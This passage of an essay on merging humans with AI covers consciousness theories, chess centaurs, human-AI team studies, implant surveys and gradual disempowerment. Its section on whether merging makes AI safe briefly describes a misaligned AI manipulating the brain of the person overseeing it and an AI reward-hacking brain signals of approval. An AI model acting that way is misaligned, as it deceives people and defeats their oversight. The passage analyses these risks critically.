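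Split-brain patients are the closest example of the reverse of this case. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum between their hemispheres, usually to control severe epilepsy. Afterwards, the speaking hemisphere may invent reasons for what the left hand has picked out. Zohny and Savulescu describe a boy whose hemispheres gave different answers when researchers asked each one separately what he wanted to be. The right hemisphere chose automobile racer, and the left chose draughtsman. Years after the operation, the left hemisphere may still react with surprise or annoyance to what the right one does.

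Findings like these led some researchers to conclude that the surgery leaves two conscious subjects in one head. Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2017 after testing two patients. Both could report whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, even when it was on the side opposite the hand they answered with, or on the left when they answered aloud. But they could not compare two pictures shown on opposite sides. Pinto's team concluded that the surgery had divided perception but not consciousness. Critics replied that the hemispheres may still exchange some information through smaller connections that survive the operation, or through cues from the body's movements.

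The dispute continues because the same patient can behave like one person in everyday life but like two in laboratory tests. So even if a woman joined to an AI acted and spoke as one person, that would not be good evidence that there was only one subject.

Zohny and Savulescu also raise the possibility that each hemisphere has its own consciousness but only one can report it. They suggest that the same could happen when two people merge completely. With an AI link, the human might be the one who cannot report. If the AI system had taken over her speech, the woman might be conscious but unable to tell anyone, like Searle's patient. Chalmers's reply to Searle would not rule this out, because a merger changes what the system does, so she could have a frightened thought that she cannot voice.

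### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are twins joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. According to Zohny and Savulescu, each twin can report what the other's eyes see and point to where someone is touching the other's body. Krista reacts to foods she dislikes when Tatiana eats them, and if something hurts one twin, both respond at once. Each can also move some limbs that the other's brain normally controls.

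Much of this comes from watching the twins and listening to them and their family, but doctors have tested some of it. In one examination, described by The New York Times Magazine in 2011, a light flashing in front of one girl also produced a response in the other's brain. The twins also say that they talk to each other silently, but Zohny and Savulescu know of no test of this. No test can show directly whether the sisters share a single experience of a taste or have two similar ones. Some researchers think they share experiences, because particular experiences seem to depend on local brain areas that both twins can use.

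However much they share, the twins seem to be two people. When Tatiana eats something that Krista can't stand, they react differently to the same mouthful. The twins are the best evidence that two subjects can share sensations and some control over their bodies without either disappearing. But their brains grew together from before birth, and neither brain is far faster or more capable than the other. An adult who connected to an AI system would lack both advantages.

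### One rule for counting subjects

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed and Christof Koch supports, gives a rule for counting subjects. It measures consciousness by a quantity called phi (Φ), which reflects how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Calculating phi means considering every way of cutting the system into parts, finding the cut that least disrupts these effects, and measuring the disruption. If some cut disrupts nothing, phi is zero and there is no single subject. Nobody can calculate phi for a whole brain, because there are far too many possible cuts.

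The theory also has an exclusion rule. When systems overlap, only the one with the highest phi is conscious. This is why the left half of a person's brain is not a second conscious subject inside her, and why two people in conversation do not form a third.

Suppose a woman's brain has a phi of 100 and an AI system's hardware has a phi of 60. If the link between them is weak, cutting it does little damage, so the joined system might have a phi of only 5. Engineers then add connections, and the joined system's phi rises to 50, 80 and 99. Up to this point there are still two subjects. When it reaches 101, the exclusion rule makes the whole system the only subject, and the woman and the AI no longer have experiences of their own.

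In *The Feeling of Life Itself*, Koch describes two people whose brains are connected by an artificial bridge. As the bridge grows, they remain separate subjects until it passes a certain strength. Then both minds vanish and a single new one replaces them, seeing through four eyes. Crossing that threshold might take very few extra connections, so the people around them might not notice any change. Chalmers rejected the sudden disappearance of experience partly because he found it incredible that one tiny change could end it. Anyone who agrees with him also has a reason to doubt the exclusion rule.

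The theory has very different implications for AI on ordinary computers. *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019), a blog post, explains that, on Koch's view, copying the brain's information processing achieves nothing unless its physical causal structure is copied too. Conventional chips have the wrong structure, so an AI running on them would probably remain outside the woman's experience, however intelligent it was. The post adds that hardware built to resemble physical neurons and their connections might have the right structure. On this theory, a buyer should worry more about the type of chip than about the AI's intelligence.

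### One broadcast or two?

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious by being broadcast across the brain. Many specialised processes in the brain work without our being aware of them, and they compete for attention. The winner's information goes out to all the others, so the person can remember it, talk about it and act on it.

Whether a merger leaves one subject or two would then depend on whether there is one shared broadcast or two. If the AI's results compete with the woman's own memories and perceptions for a place in her broadcast, she is one subject with more to be conscious of. If the AI has its own workspace and the two only exchange messages, there may be two subjects in very close contact. A link could also start with two separate workspaces that gradually become one, with no clear moment at which a subject disappeared.

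In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported workspace-like structure in a language model, so an AI system with its own workspace is no longer purely hypothetical. This does not show that the model is conscious, since workspace theory may be wrong or the resemblance may be too loose. But according to Mogensen, Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's main developers, sees no reason why simulating the right brain architecture would not produce an artificial consciousness. People who accept his view have to take seriously the possibility of a second conscious subject.

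### The same merger on different theories

In *Combining Minds* (2019), the philosopher Luke Roelofs argues that subjects can overlap and combine, so that a person can be part of a larger conscious whole and still be conscious herself. On this view, two subjects could share a single experience, as two houses share a wall. The Hogan twins fit this view well. The view also makes a merger less frightening, although a person who survived as part of a larger subject might have little influence over what it did.

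The table covers one case, a woman whose link to an AI system has become about as strong as the connection between her brain's hemispheres.

| View | Who is conscious afterwards | What the merger is for her |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information, brain-like hardware | One new subject, if its phi is highest | The end of her own experience |
| Integrated information, ordinary chips | Probably the woman alone | A powerful tool |
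| Global workspace, one broadcast | One subject with more to be aware of | Growth |
| Global workspace, two broadcasts | Possibly two subjects | Very close contact with another mind |
| Biological view, AI not alive | The woman alone | A powerful tool |
| Roelofs, if the AI has experiences | The woman, the AI and perhaps the whole | Sharing |

She could behave exactly the same in every row. Whether the new subject in the first row still counts as her is a question about personal identity. Someone who cares mainly about memory and character may find that row less alarming than someone who cares about her own stream of experience.

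Experiments have not yet shown which row is right. In April 2025, the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published the largest direct test of integrated information theory against the workspace theory. Supporters of each theory had agreed in advance on what it predicted. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters, each shown for up to 1.5 seconds.

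Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the picture. Those areas held information about the picture throughout, but the researchers did not find lasting synchronisation. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing. The front of the brain also carried less detail about the pictures than the theory implied.

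The results challenged both theories but refuted neither. The experiments tested where and when activity occurs in ordinary brains. They did not measure phi or test the exclusion rule, and no participant's brain was joined to another person's or to a machine, so the parts of the theories that matter most for a merger are still untested. Integrated information theory is also unusually controversial. In 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

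Trying a strong link for a week and then disconnecting it would not settle whose experience the week had been. The user would probably remember it as something she had lived through herself. But her brain would have been storing memories throughout, so she would remember it that way whether she had experienced it herself, had shared it with the AI, or had been absent while some other subject used her brain.

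## What the human part contributes as AI improves

Even if a merger preserved the same person, with her own conscious experience, it might not let her keep pace with AI, which is its supporters' main goal. Erler and Müller point out that although Musk's reason for merging is clear enough, it is unclear how merging would make people so much more capable. AI systems improve with each new model, while the brain linked to them stays much the same.

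### The slowest step

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl observed that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less, because the other parts come to take up most of the time. Engineers call his formula Amdahl's law, and it applies to a merged human and AI too:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 - h)/k)

Here *h* is the share of the work that must pass through the brain, and the machine does the rest *k* times faster than a person would.

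Suppose a project would take a woman 100 hours on her own, and five of those hours go on decisions that only she can make, so *h* is 5%. A machine 100 times as fast as her does the other 95 hours of work in 57 minutes. The project then takes just under six hours, which is about 17 times faster. If the machine becomes 1,000 times as fast, the project still takes just over five hours. The speed-up can never exceed 20 times, however fast the machine gets, because her decisions still take five hours.

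A rival that skips the human step would finish in one hour with the first machine and six minutes with the second. Anyone competing with that rival has a strong reason to let the machine make more of the decisions.

| Share of work that passes through the brain | Speed-up, machine 100 times faster | Speed-up, machine 1,000 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 20 |
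| 1% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| None | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

A faster connection to the brain would help a little. If the woman spends four of her five hours thinking and one hour reading and typing, a perfect link could save her that hour. The speed-up with the first machine would rise from about 17 to about 20, and the highest possible speed-up from 20 to 25. To gain much more, she would have to think faster, and people seem to make deliberate choices at only about 10 bits a second.

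Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size and that the woman and the machine take turns. She could instead use her five hours to direct a project a thousand times larger, or make decisions about one part while the machine works on another. Her output could then keep growing, but each of her decisions would have to cover far more of the machine's work, so the human share would still shrink.

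### Taking the brain out of the way

Chalmers remarks that people who want to match machines will probably have to give up their biological core. This fits the calculation, since the only way to remove the limit is to stop sending work through the brain. Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose AI systems take two years to design successors that run twice as fast. Those successors need one year for the next design, and the generations after that need six months, then three. In theory, an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years, although Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would prevent this.

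Now suppose that a person has to do 5% of the work in the first two-year round, or about five weeks, and that every later round also needs five weeks of her time. After four years, the team would have finished only four generations. It would reach its tenth about ten months later than machines working alone. That delay might be worthwhile to keep a say in the outcome, but not for a company racing a competitor that doesn't wait.

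Kitamura suggests enlarging the human part by adding brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In his model, the extra tissue lets a person genuinely consent to more, but adding more of it puts her identity at greater risk, so he favours combining a limited amount of tissue with a machine. He assumes that the tissue could grow without limit, but even then it would work at the speed of neurons, so the delay would remain.

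The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain implants were an unlikely route to superhuman intelligence. One of his reasons, according to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, is that implants carry substantial health risks. He also argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits from devices outside the body. A person can already read a screen with her eyes, which feed a large area of the brain that is very good at interpreting what she sees. More data would not make her think much faster unless the rest of her brain could keep up. Upgrading all of it would take a prosthesis for the whole brain, which Bostrom considered another name for artificial general intelligence.

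Anders Sandberg, who studies human enhancement, raised another practical problem in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*. He can upgrade his phone at a shop, but to upgrade an implant he would need to have something removed from his brain in hospital. A company could avoid this by running the AI on outside computers and leaving only a simple link in the skull, but the brain would then be the one part of the system that nobody could upgrade.

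### What happened in chess

Chess players have worked for decades with machines that became better than them. In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1997, as world champion, he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. The next year he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program during the game. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he described the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

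In chess, pairing humans with programs worked at first. Between 2005 and 2008, people, programs and mixed teams known as "centaurs" competed in eight freestyle tournaments. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a centaur consistently came first, even though the programs were already stronger than any human. The human made the final decision on each move, and centaur players said it was important to know what their program did better and worse than they did.

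Evidence from the moves themselves is less one-sided. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 best scores for matching the later program's moves, but slightly fewer than half of the best scores for avoiding errors. The comparison is imperfect because some of the computers had more time to calculate.

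As chess programs improved, the human's job in a centaur, or human-computer team, disappeared. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human usually decided which program to follow when two of them disagreed. The programs then became so strong that it no longer made sense for a human to choose. Another program now makes the choice, which matters again because today's best programs work in such different ways.

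Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, call a person in this position an "asymmetric error channel". When the program is nearly always right, someone who overrules it has many more chances to spoil its move than to improve it. They also cite a study of chess tournaments in which ordinary chess skill predicted success less well once strong programs took part, while skill at choosing and tuning programs became more important. The human contribution shifted to this kind of work before it shrank, and something similar could happen in other fields.

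Shoresh and Loewenstein tested whether a weaker partner can still contribute. They paired Maia, a chess program that learned to imitate human players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" program chose between their suggestions. A score of 1 meant winning every game, and a draw counted as half a win.

When the partners were about equally strong, Maia scored 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35. Together they scored 0.54 with a manager trained only on the results of their games. With an expert chess program as manager, they scored at most about 0.50, perhaps because the program evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. With a manager that could foresee how both partners and their opponent would play, which is impossible in a real game, they scored 0.80.

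The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions, and the teams gained less. In the more unequal pairs, neither realistic manager did better than Leela alone. The manager with foresight still did, although it seldom chose Maia's move. So Maia had a few valuable moves to contribute, but neither realistic manager could reliably identify them. Maia only imitates human moves, though, and a real person might know when she had seen something Leela had missed.

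avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passed on a harsher verdict from the writer Gwern, who claimed that no useful team of human and machine will last more than ten years because the human soon becomes a liability. A commenter objected that chess, with its fixed rules and no hidden information, is a poor guide to everything else people do. Gwern answered that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should then not have generalised from chess when centaurs were winning. That is a fair reply, but it is a reason to look at evidence from other kinds of work.

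### Mixed teams in other work

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people did considerably better with AI than without it. But the teams did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better partner working alone.

The average combines two opposite results. Teams beat the better partner working alone by 0.46 standard deviations when that partner was the human, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. Teams also did worse than the better partner alone when choosing from a fixed set of options. They seemed to do better when creating something, such as a text or an image, but there were too few of these results to be sure.

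One experiment used the same set-up for different tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in two of them.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

AI raised people's score on the hotel reviews by 14 percentage points, but they would have scored even higher by accepting every answer it gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. With the birds, people knew enough to correct the AI's mistakes.

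In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on newer, generative AI systems. Human-AI teams again beat people working alone, this time by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever partner, human or AI, did better alone. The problem therefore persisted with more capable AI, though this is not clear evidence that teams are getting worse, since the two studies' margins of error overlap and they cover different experiments.

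Teams did better when the partners divided the work. This does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. But the explanation is plausible, since a person who handles only the parts she is good at has fewer chances to overrule a better partner.

The hotel review experiment gives a reason to doubt that a direct link to the brain would work better than the ordinary computers people generally used in these experiments, though supporters of merging might expect it to. The AI's answer was a single bit of information, "real" or "fake", and people had no trouble receiving it. They probably had difficulty knowing when it was wrong, and a faster connection would not help with that.

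### How quickly the human share can shrink

The researchers' own methods show how quickly AI is taking over skilled work. For the 2024 analysis, they started with 5,126 papers and found 74 that met their criteria. For the new one, AI agents had screened 15,495 records by October 26, 2026, selected 2,403 for full review and extracted results from 420. The agents repeat the process on a schedule, so the analysis keeps growing.

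The researchers wrote the rules, assembled the first set of papers and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which was only about 0.2% of the total at the screening stage. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the agents can miss or misread studies, and that larger independent checks are needed. The human share of the work shrank partly because AI became more capable, and partly because people checked only a small sample of its work. A company under pressure from competitors could also save work by checking only a small sample, but with less care.

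### What people could still be for

Amdahl's law accounts for how long the human step takes but not for how much it matters. A passenger needs only a few seconds to tell a driver where to go, but the whole journey depends on that instruction. Ciancarini and Pareschi think that even when a machine makes better individual decisions, people can still add value by setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions. A merged person might therefore supply the aims and leave nearly all the work to the AI.

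This is the best reply to the bottleneck argument, but people often find out what they want only when they see the options. Suppose a question about the woman's values comes up once in every 100 hours of work at human speed. An AI system working at 1,000 times that speed would have a new question for her every six minutes, day and night. It would have to wait for her, guess, or ask her only the most important questions. She could also state her aims by speaking, so the reply supports a human role more than it supports an implant.

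Rules could also require a person to make certain decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues note that full automation is sometimes impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and that AI then only needs to help people do better than they would alone. If every competitor has to follow the same rule, nobody gains by dropping the human step. But someone who must approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, so the rule would also need to limit the number of decisions per person, or approval could become a formality.

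Finally, people may want to take part even if they add nothing. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, a Chess.com blog post, says that almost nobody watches programs play each other, while chess between humans is thriving. This is encouraging for art, sport and conversation, where people care who is taking part, but less relevant to a hospital or a power grid, where they mostly care about the result.

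People can also learn from AI without having surgery or staying connected to it. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers extracted new chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters then performed better than before, even without AlphaZero's help. They did not catch up with the program, but they understood more chess.

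### Would merging make AI safe?

Some supporters want to merge with AI to make it less dangerous, not only to keep up with it. In his slides *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Trent McConaghy presents one path on which AI becomes superintelligent and creates risks, and another on which humans become superintelligent too. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes superhuman minds that work much like the human brain as a solution to AI safety, and includes brain implants among the ways to create them.

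Merging might help for three main reasons: the human and the AI would share interests, the human could oversee the AI faster, and human values would be part of the combined system.

A physical connection does not give two parties the same aims. A tapeworm, for example, lives inside its host but harms it. The idea of shared interests depends on an AI system harming itself if it harms the person it is joined to, but a system that served millions of people would lose almost nothing if one of them came to harm. Even a system that needed human brains to work would have a reason to keep them working, but not to let their owners decide anything.

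An implant might speed up oversight by detecting the alarm of a woman supervising an AI and stopping it before she could reach a button. But if she takes half a second to react, an AI working at 1,000 times human speed has already done what would take a person more than eight minutes. If the implant cut her reaction time to 0.3 seconds, the AI could still do five minutes' worth of human work before it stopped. She would also have to recognise the danger first, and she might not understand what the AI was doing. Engineers could help her more by making the AI pause before any action it could not undo.

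A human brain can be part of the system without the person's values controlling what the system does. The imaginary implant that makes the AI's top-ranked option feel more appealing would steer a woman's choices but leave her values unchanged. People's values are not always safe either, and a cruel or reckless person with superhuman abilities could do more damage than before.

The whole strategy also faces a serious objection. An aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues what people want it to, is safe without being linked to a brain. If the AI is misaligned, the link gives it access to the person who is supposed to control it.

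A misaligned AI would gain more access to its user through a device that both records and stimulates the brain than through one that only records. Recording alone could let it learn what frightens or persuades her, but with stimulation it might also be able to calm her when she should be alarmed. Existing implants have changed patients' moods, and one made a man manic, so this danger exists even if the device can't read or write detailed thoughts. A person overseeing a dangerous AI should not let that AI alter her judgement.

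The objection is less clear-cut in practice, because alignment comes in degrees and people may not know for certain whether a system is aligned. Someone could reasonably hope that a link would reveal problems while they were still small. But Merge Labs expects its technology to take many years, and it would help little if superhuman AI arrived first. During those years, researchers could test AI systems without connecting them to anyone's brain.

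A more modest proposal, only recording volunteers' brain activity, is easier to defend. The recordings could give researchers another source of information about what people want, alongside their words and choices. This would still need care, because an AI system rewarded for producing brain signals of approval might learn to trigger them without doing anything that deserved approval. But a small group of volunteers could provide the data, perhaps with headsets instead of implants, and nobody else would have to merge with AI.

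## Whether humanity would remain an independent species

If enough people merged with AI, those who didn't might remain a separate biological species but lose their political independence. Chimpanzees, for example, are a separate species, but humans decide how much forest they have left.

### What would count as a new species

Biologists define a species in several ways. The interbreeding concept, which Ernst Mayr made famous in the 1940s, defines it as a group whose members can have fertile offspring with each other but not with outsiders. Lineage concepts define it as a line of ancestors and descendants that evolves separately from other lines. A group can count as a separate species under one definition but not the other. Neanderthals had children with modern humans, but many biologists consider them a separate species because they had evolved apart from us for hundreds of thousands of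 years.

An implant does not create a new species under either definition, because children do not inherit it. In the 1880s August Weismann cut the tails off several generations of mice, and their pups still grew tails. Two parents with implants would likewise have a baby with an ordinary human brain.

The gene therapy that Merge Labs would need comes a little closer to creating a new species. An adult who had it would not pass the new genes on, as long as the treatment reached only her brain. But parents might one day want doctors to alter embryos so that children grew up ready for the link, and those children would pass the change on. A few extra genes would still not stop them from having children with people without them. A new species would emerge only if further changes made that impossible, or if the two groups had children separately for a very long time.

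Copying minds onto computers would be a sharper break. The copies could multiply without genes or mating, so the interbreeding concept would not apply to them. Under a lineage concept, they would be a new line branching off from ours, and so would people who replaced their whole bodies with artificial parts and then built their own successors.

None of this would end *Homo sapiens*, as long as enough people went on having children in the usual way.

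### Is altering the species wrong in itself?

Some critics think nobody should create a new kind of human, even if the old kind survives. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed a treaty to prevent this, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Countries that joined would have to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one with deliberate heritable changes. Annas and his co-authors thought such techniques could be seen as crimes against humanity, although they acknowledged that no law yet treated them that way.

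They argued that human rights are founded on everyone belonging to one species, so changing the species threatens that foundation. They also thought that no scientist or company has the moral authority to redesign humanity. They wanted the decision left to a body representing everyone on the planet, with those who want the change having to show that it would do more good than harm.

The last argument Annas and colleagues make is that the new "posthumans" might consider ordinary people fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might attack first out of fear. But they also grant that cloning could save humanity if a catastrophe made everyone sterile. So even they think that whether altering the species is wrong depends on the consequences.

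The treaty covers embryos and reproductive cells, so it would allow a merger that didn't change anyone's genes. The argument about authority still applies to implants, because a company that tried to make merging universal would be deciding for all humans without asking them.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks every human has a special moral status because of an essential human quality, which he calls "Factor X". He worries that if enhanced people appeared, infants, disabled people or anyone without enhancements might lose some of that status, and with it the equal dignity on which liberal democracy depends.

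Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replied that posthumans could have dignity in both senses of the word. One is moral status, the right to a basic level of respect. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from anyone else. The other is excellence of character, which people already have to very different degrees, and posthumans might have more of it than we do. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that he does not confront the warnings against a posthuman world in the work of Aurel Kolnai, a philosopher who wrote about dignity as a quality.

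Bostrom also doubted that there would be two hostile species. He expected people with different enhancements to form a continuum that overlapped with unenhanced people. He noted that the tallest 90% of people could in principle join forces to kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but that laws and institutions hold society together despite its members' unequal abilities.

He is right that posthumans could have dignity, but Fukuyama's worry is about ordinary people. In past expansions of moral status, the powerful granted that status to the powerless. With a merger, the newcomers would be the powerful ones, and the question would be whether they respected everyone else. The comparison with tall people is also weak, because tall people have no common interest and no special way to coordinate, while people linked to the same AI system might have both.

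### Would people accept an implant?

Humanity is independent if human beings can maintain themselves, decide their own affairs and refuse to join their brains to AI. They can depend on machines such as tractors and still maintain themselves, because a tractor cannot bargain with the farmer who uses it. They would lose this part of their independence if they could get food, power or medicine only with the consent of merged people or AI systems.

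The freedom to refuse a brain implant may seem secure, because most people don't want one. Pew Research Center (2022) asked US adults about a chip that would let them process information faster and more accurately. 20% wanted one for themselves, and 78% did not. Of those surveyed, 56% thought widespread use would be bad for society, 13% thought it would be good, and the rest were unsure.

According to Fortune (2022), the survey covered 10,260 people, and 59% found the chip more acceptable if they could switch its effects off. According to a later Pew Research Center summary, 83% wanted stricter testing, 32% favoured using chips to turn thoughts into text, and 25% favoured using them to search the internet.

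YouGov asked a broader question in 17 countries and regions. *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, July 2024) reported that 20% of people (25% of men and 15% of women) would consider getting a chip in their brain. Considering an implant is a weaker commitment than wanting one. Both surveys came before Neuralink linked an implant to an AI agent, so opinions may have changed. Neither asked about a full merger, which would presumably put more people off.

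But most of the Americans in Pew's survey also expected that people would feel pressure to get a chip. They may be right.

### Three groups in one country

In an invented example, a country has 100 adults: 70 have no implant, 25 have a moderate implant for memory or mood, and 5 have merged with AI. At first, a person without an implant earns 1 unit a year, a person with a moderate implant earns 1.1, and a merged person earns 20. Twenty years later, merged people have taken over much of the work and earn 100 each, while people without implants earn 0.5 and those with moderate implants earn 0.6. Everyone pays the same rate of income tax.

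| | No implant | Moderate implant | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Share of income tax at first | 35% | 14% | 51% |
| Share of income tax 20 years later | 6% | 3% | 91% |
| Source of income | Fewer jobs, more state support | Much the same | Work that requires the link |
| Who keeps the power on | Merged engineers | Merged engineers | Merged engineers and the link's owner |

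The 70 people without implants have more than enough votes to tax the five merged people and share the money. But if those five left, the country would lose 91% of its income tax revenue and the engineers who run its power grid, so their threat to leave could outweigh the 70 votes. The 25 people with moderate implants have little more leverage than the 70, since remembering a few more words doesn't qualify them to run the grid.

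People who merged with AI would not be independent, because they would lose their livelihoods if the company that owns the link raised its price or switched it off. If everyone else depended on five such people, they would depend on that company too.

People who don't want to merge with AI could end up doing so without anyone forcing them. Suppose that 20% of adults want the link from the start, the same share that wanted a chip in Pew's survey. The other 80% refuse until refusing costs them too much, and their limits are spread evenly from almost nothing to 40% of their income. As more people get the link, employers, schools and public offices begin to assume that everyone has it. Suppose that refusing therefore costs 0.5% of income for every 1% of adults who are linked.

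In a hypothetical population where 20% of people have linked their brains to AI, refusing the link costs 10% of income. That is too much for a quarter of the reluctant 80%, so the linked share rises to 40%. Refusing then costs 20% of income, which raises the share to 60%. The cost keeps rising as more people accept, until the share reaches 80% and then 100%. No one breaks a law or threatens anyone, but four in five people end up with a link they did not want.

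If the disadvantage of refusing were half as large, the spread would stop at 40%. So in this example the outcome depends on that disadvantage as well as on the number of enthusiasts. Rules that kept jobs, schools and public services open to people without the link could protect the right to refuse better than a law that merely stated it. The example doesn't account for people changing their attitude to the link. They might worry less about it when their friends turned out to be fine, or become more determined to refuse when they saw what it did to their friends.

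### Institutions that stop needing people

People could lose much of their influence even if nobody merged with AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep institutions serving their interests openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions need their work. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and a ruler who needs soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to shoot. In the United States, pay for human labour has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%.

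AI could weaken this influence step by step:

1. Firms that let AI systems make more decisions outcompete firms that insist on close human oversight.
2. Wages shrink, so people have less to spend and firms have less reason to make what people want.
3. The government comes to live on taxes from AI profits, and has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Something similar happens in "rentier states", which live on oil money instead of taxing their people.
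4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

This could happen without any AI system planning it or wanting power. People might grow richer for a time while losing influence, a condition that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems had outbid them. A state income for everyone would help financially, but it would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

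*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how people who opt out of using AI could end up at a disadvantage. As AI systems handle more of culture and social life, these people would miss more, and some activities might require an AI system in the way that a court case requires a lawyer.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. This criticism is fair, since a long pause would give voters time to change the rules while institutions still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can still intervene, though they know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

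Merged people might slow humanity's gradual disempowerment. If they could do what AI systems do, institutions would still need some humans, who would still have families, votes and a reason to care about clean air. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes, among other remedies, developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and remain competitive. A merged person who stayed in control could do a similar job, and would have her own interests at stake.

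They seem more likely to speed it up. The brain would be the slowest part of the merged system, so employers would have a reason to value the AI part and give the human part less to do. Merging could also make it harder to see what was happening. The five merged adults in the example earn 91% of all income, and official statistics might record all of it as wages. Labour's share of the economy would then look healthy even though nobody needed the work of the other 95. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure the AI share of the economy separately, but it would be hard to tell which part of a merged worker had earned the money.

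### What competition selects for

Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" describes a bleaker possibility. Much of what people value, such as humour, art, play and friendship, may have survived because it once helped our ancestors to reproduce. In a population of minds that could be copied and edited, these traits might only waste time, and minds that did nothing but work would then multiply faster. Bostrom also imagined minds handing over their abilities one by one to specialised programs until no conscious person was left.

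If competition continues, a small difference in earnings is enough to nearly eliminate a group of minds. Suppose half of all minds spend a tenth of their time on play and therefore earn a tenth less, while the other half only work. Each year the minds rent a fixed number of computers, and each group gets a share in proportion to what it earns. The playful minds run on 26% of the computers after ten years and about 1% after 44 years, even though nobody has attacked them or disapproved of play.

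The result depends on play being useless and competition having no limits. But playful minds might win if they had better ideas, and societies already restrict competition, for example by banning child labour even where it would be profitable. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what could prevent a future that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government, strong cooperation between countries, or a strong advantage for defenders could do so in principle. The defensive advantage would let a group drop out of the race without being conquered.

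Assadi gives farming as a case where competition, rather than anyone's choice, changed human life. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the economist Robin Hanson expects competition to fill an economy of uploaded people mostly with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals. Such a population could descend from humans and think like them, but have little in common with the humanity people hope to preserve.

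Selection pressure matters less for people with today's implants, because they still reproduce slowly and can't copy their minds. But companies could copy and edit the AI half of a merger every year. If customers chose the version that made them most productive, versions that left time for grief or daydreaming might lose out.

### Linked minds

People could also merge with each other through AI, and a society of closely linked minds might not consist of independent individuals. Lyreskog and colleagues define a collective mind as two or more individuals who sense, think or decide together in real time. They sort the technologies by how directly each one acts on the brain and how many ways information flows. These range from messaging apps to "MacroMinds", in which everyone's brain exchanges signals with everyone else's. In the strong form, the members would give rise to a new joint entity.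 Lyreskog and colleagues think that identity, agency and responsibility become harder to trace as technologies get closer to MacroMinds.

Danaher and Petersen argue in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* that such a society could be desirable. In passages quoted on organism.earth, they define it broadly as a society whose members together form a further agent of some moral significance. By that definition, people already take part in many minor hiveminds. They believe that humans are drifting towards closer ones, and that a hivemind could let conscious beings flourish. They also argue for being open-minded about values, so people should not reject a hivemind in advance because they now value individuality.

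Loneliness, misunderstanding and war all come partly from the fact that people cannot share each other's thoughts. A group whose brains were joined could also pool what its members know. Lyreskog and colleagues report that "swarm intelligence" software, which combines people's judgements, has improved predictions of sports results and the diagnosis of pneumonia in experiments. But that software needs no implants, so its results are not a reason to have surgery.

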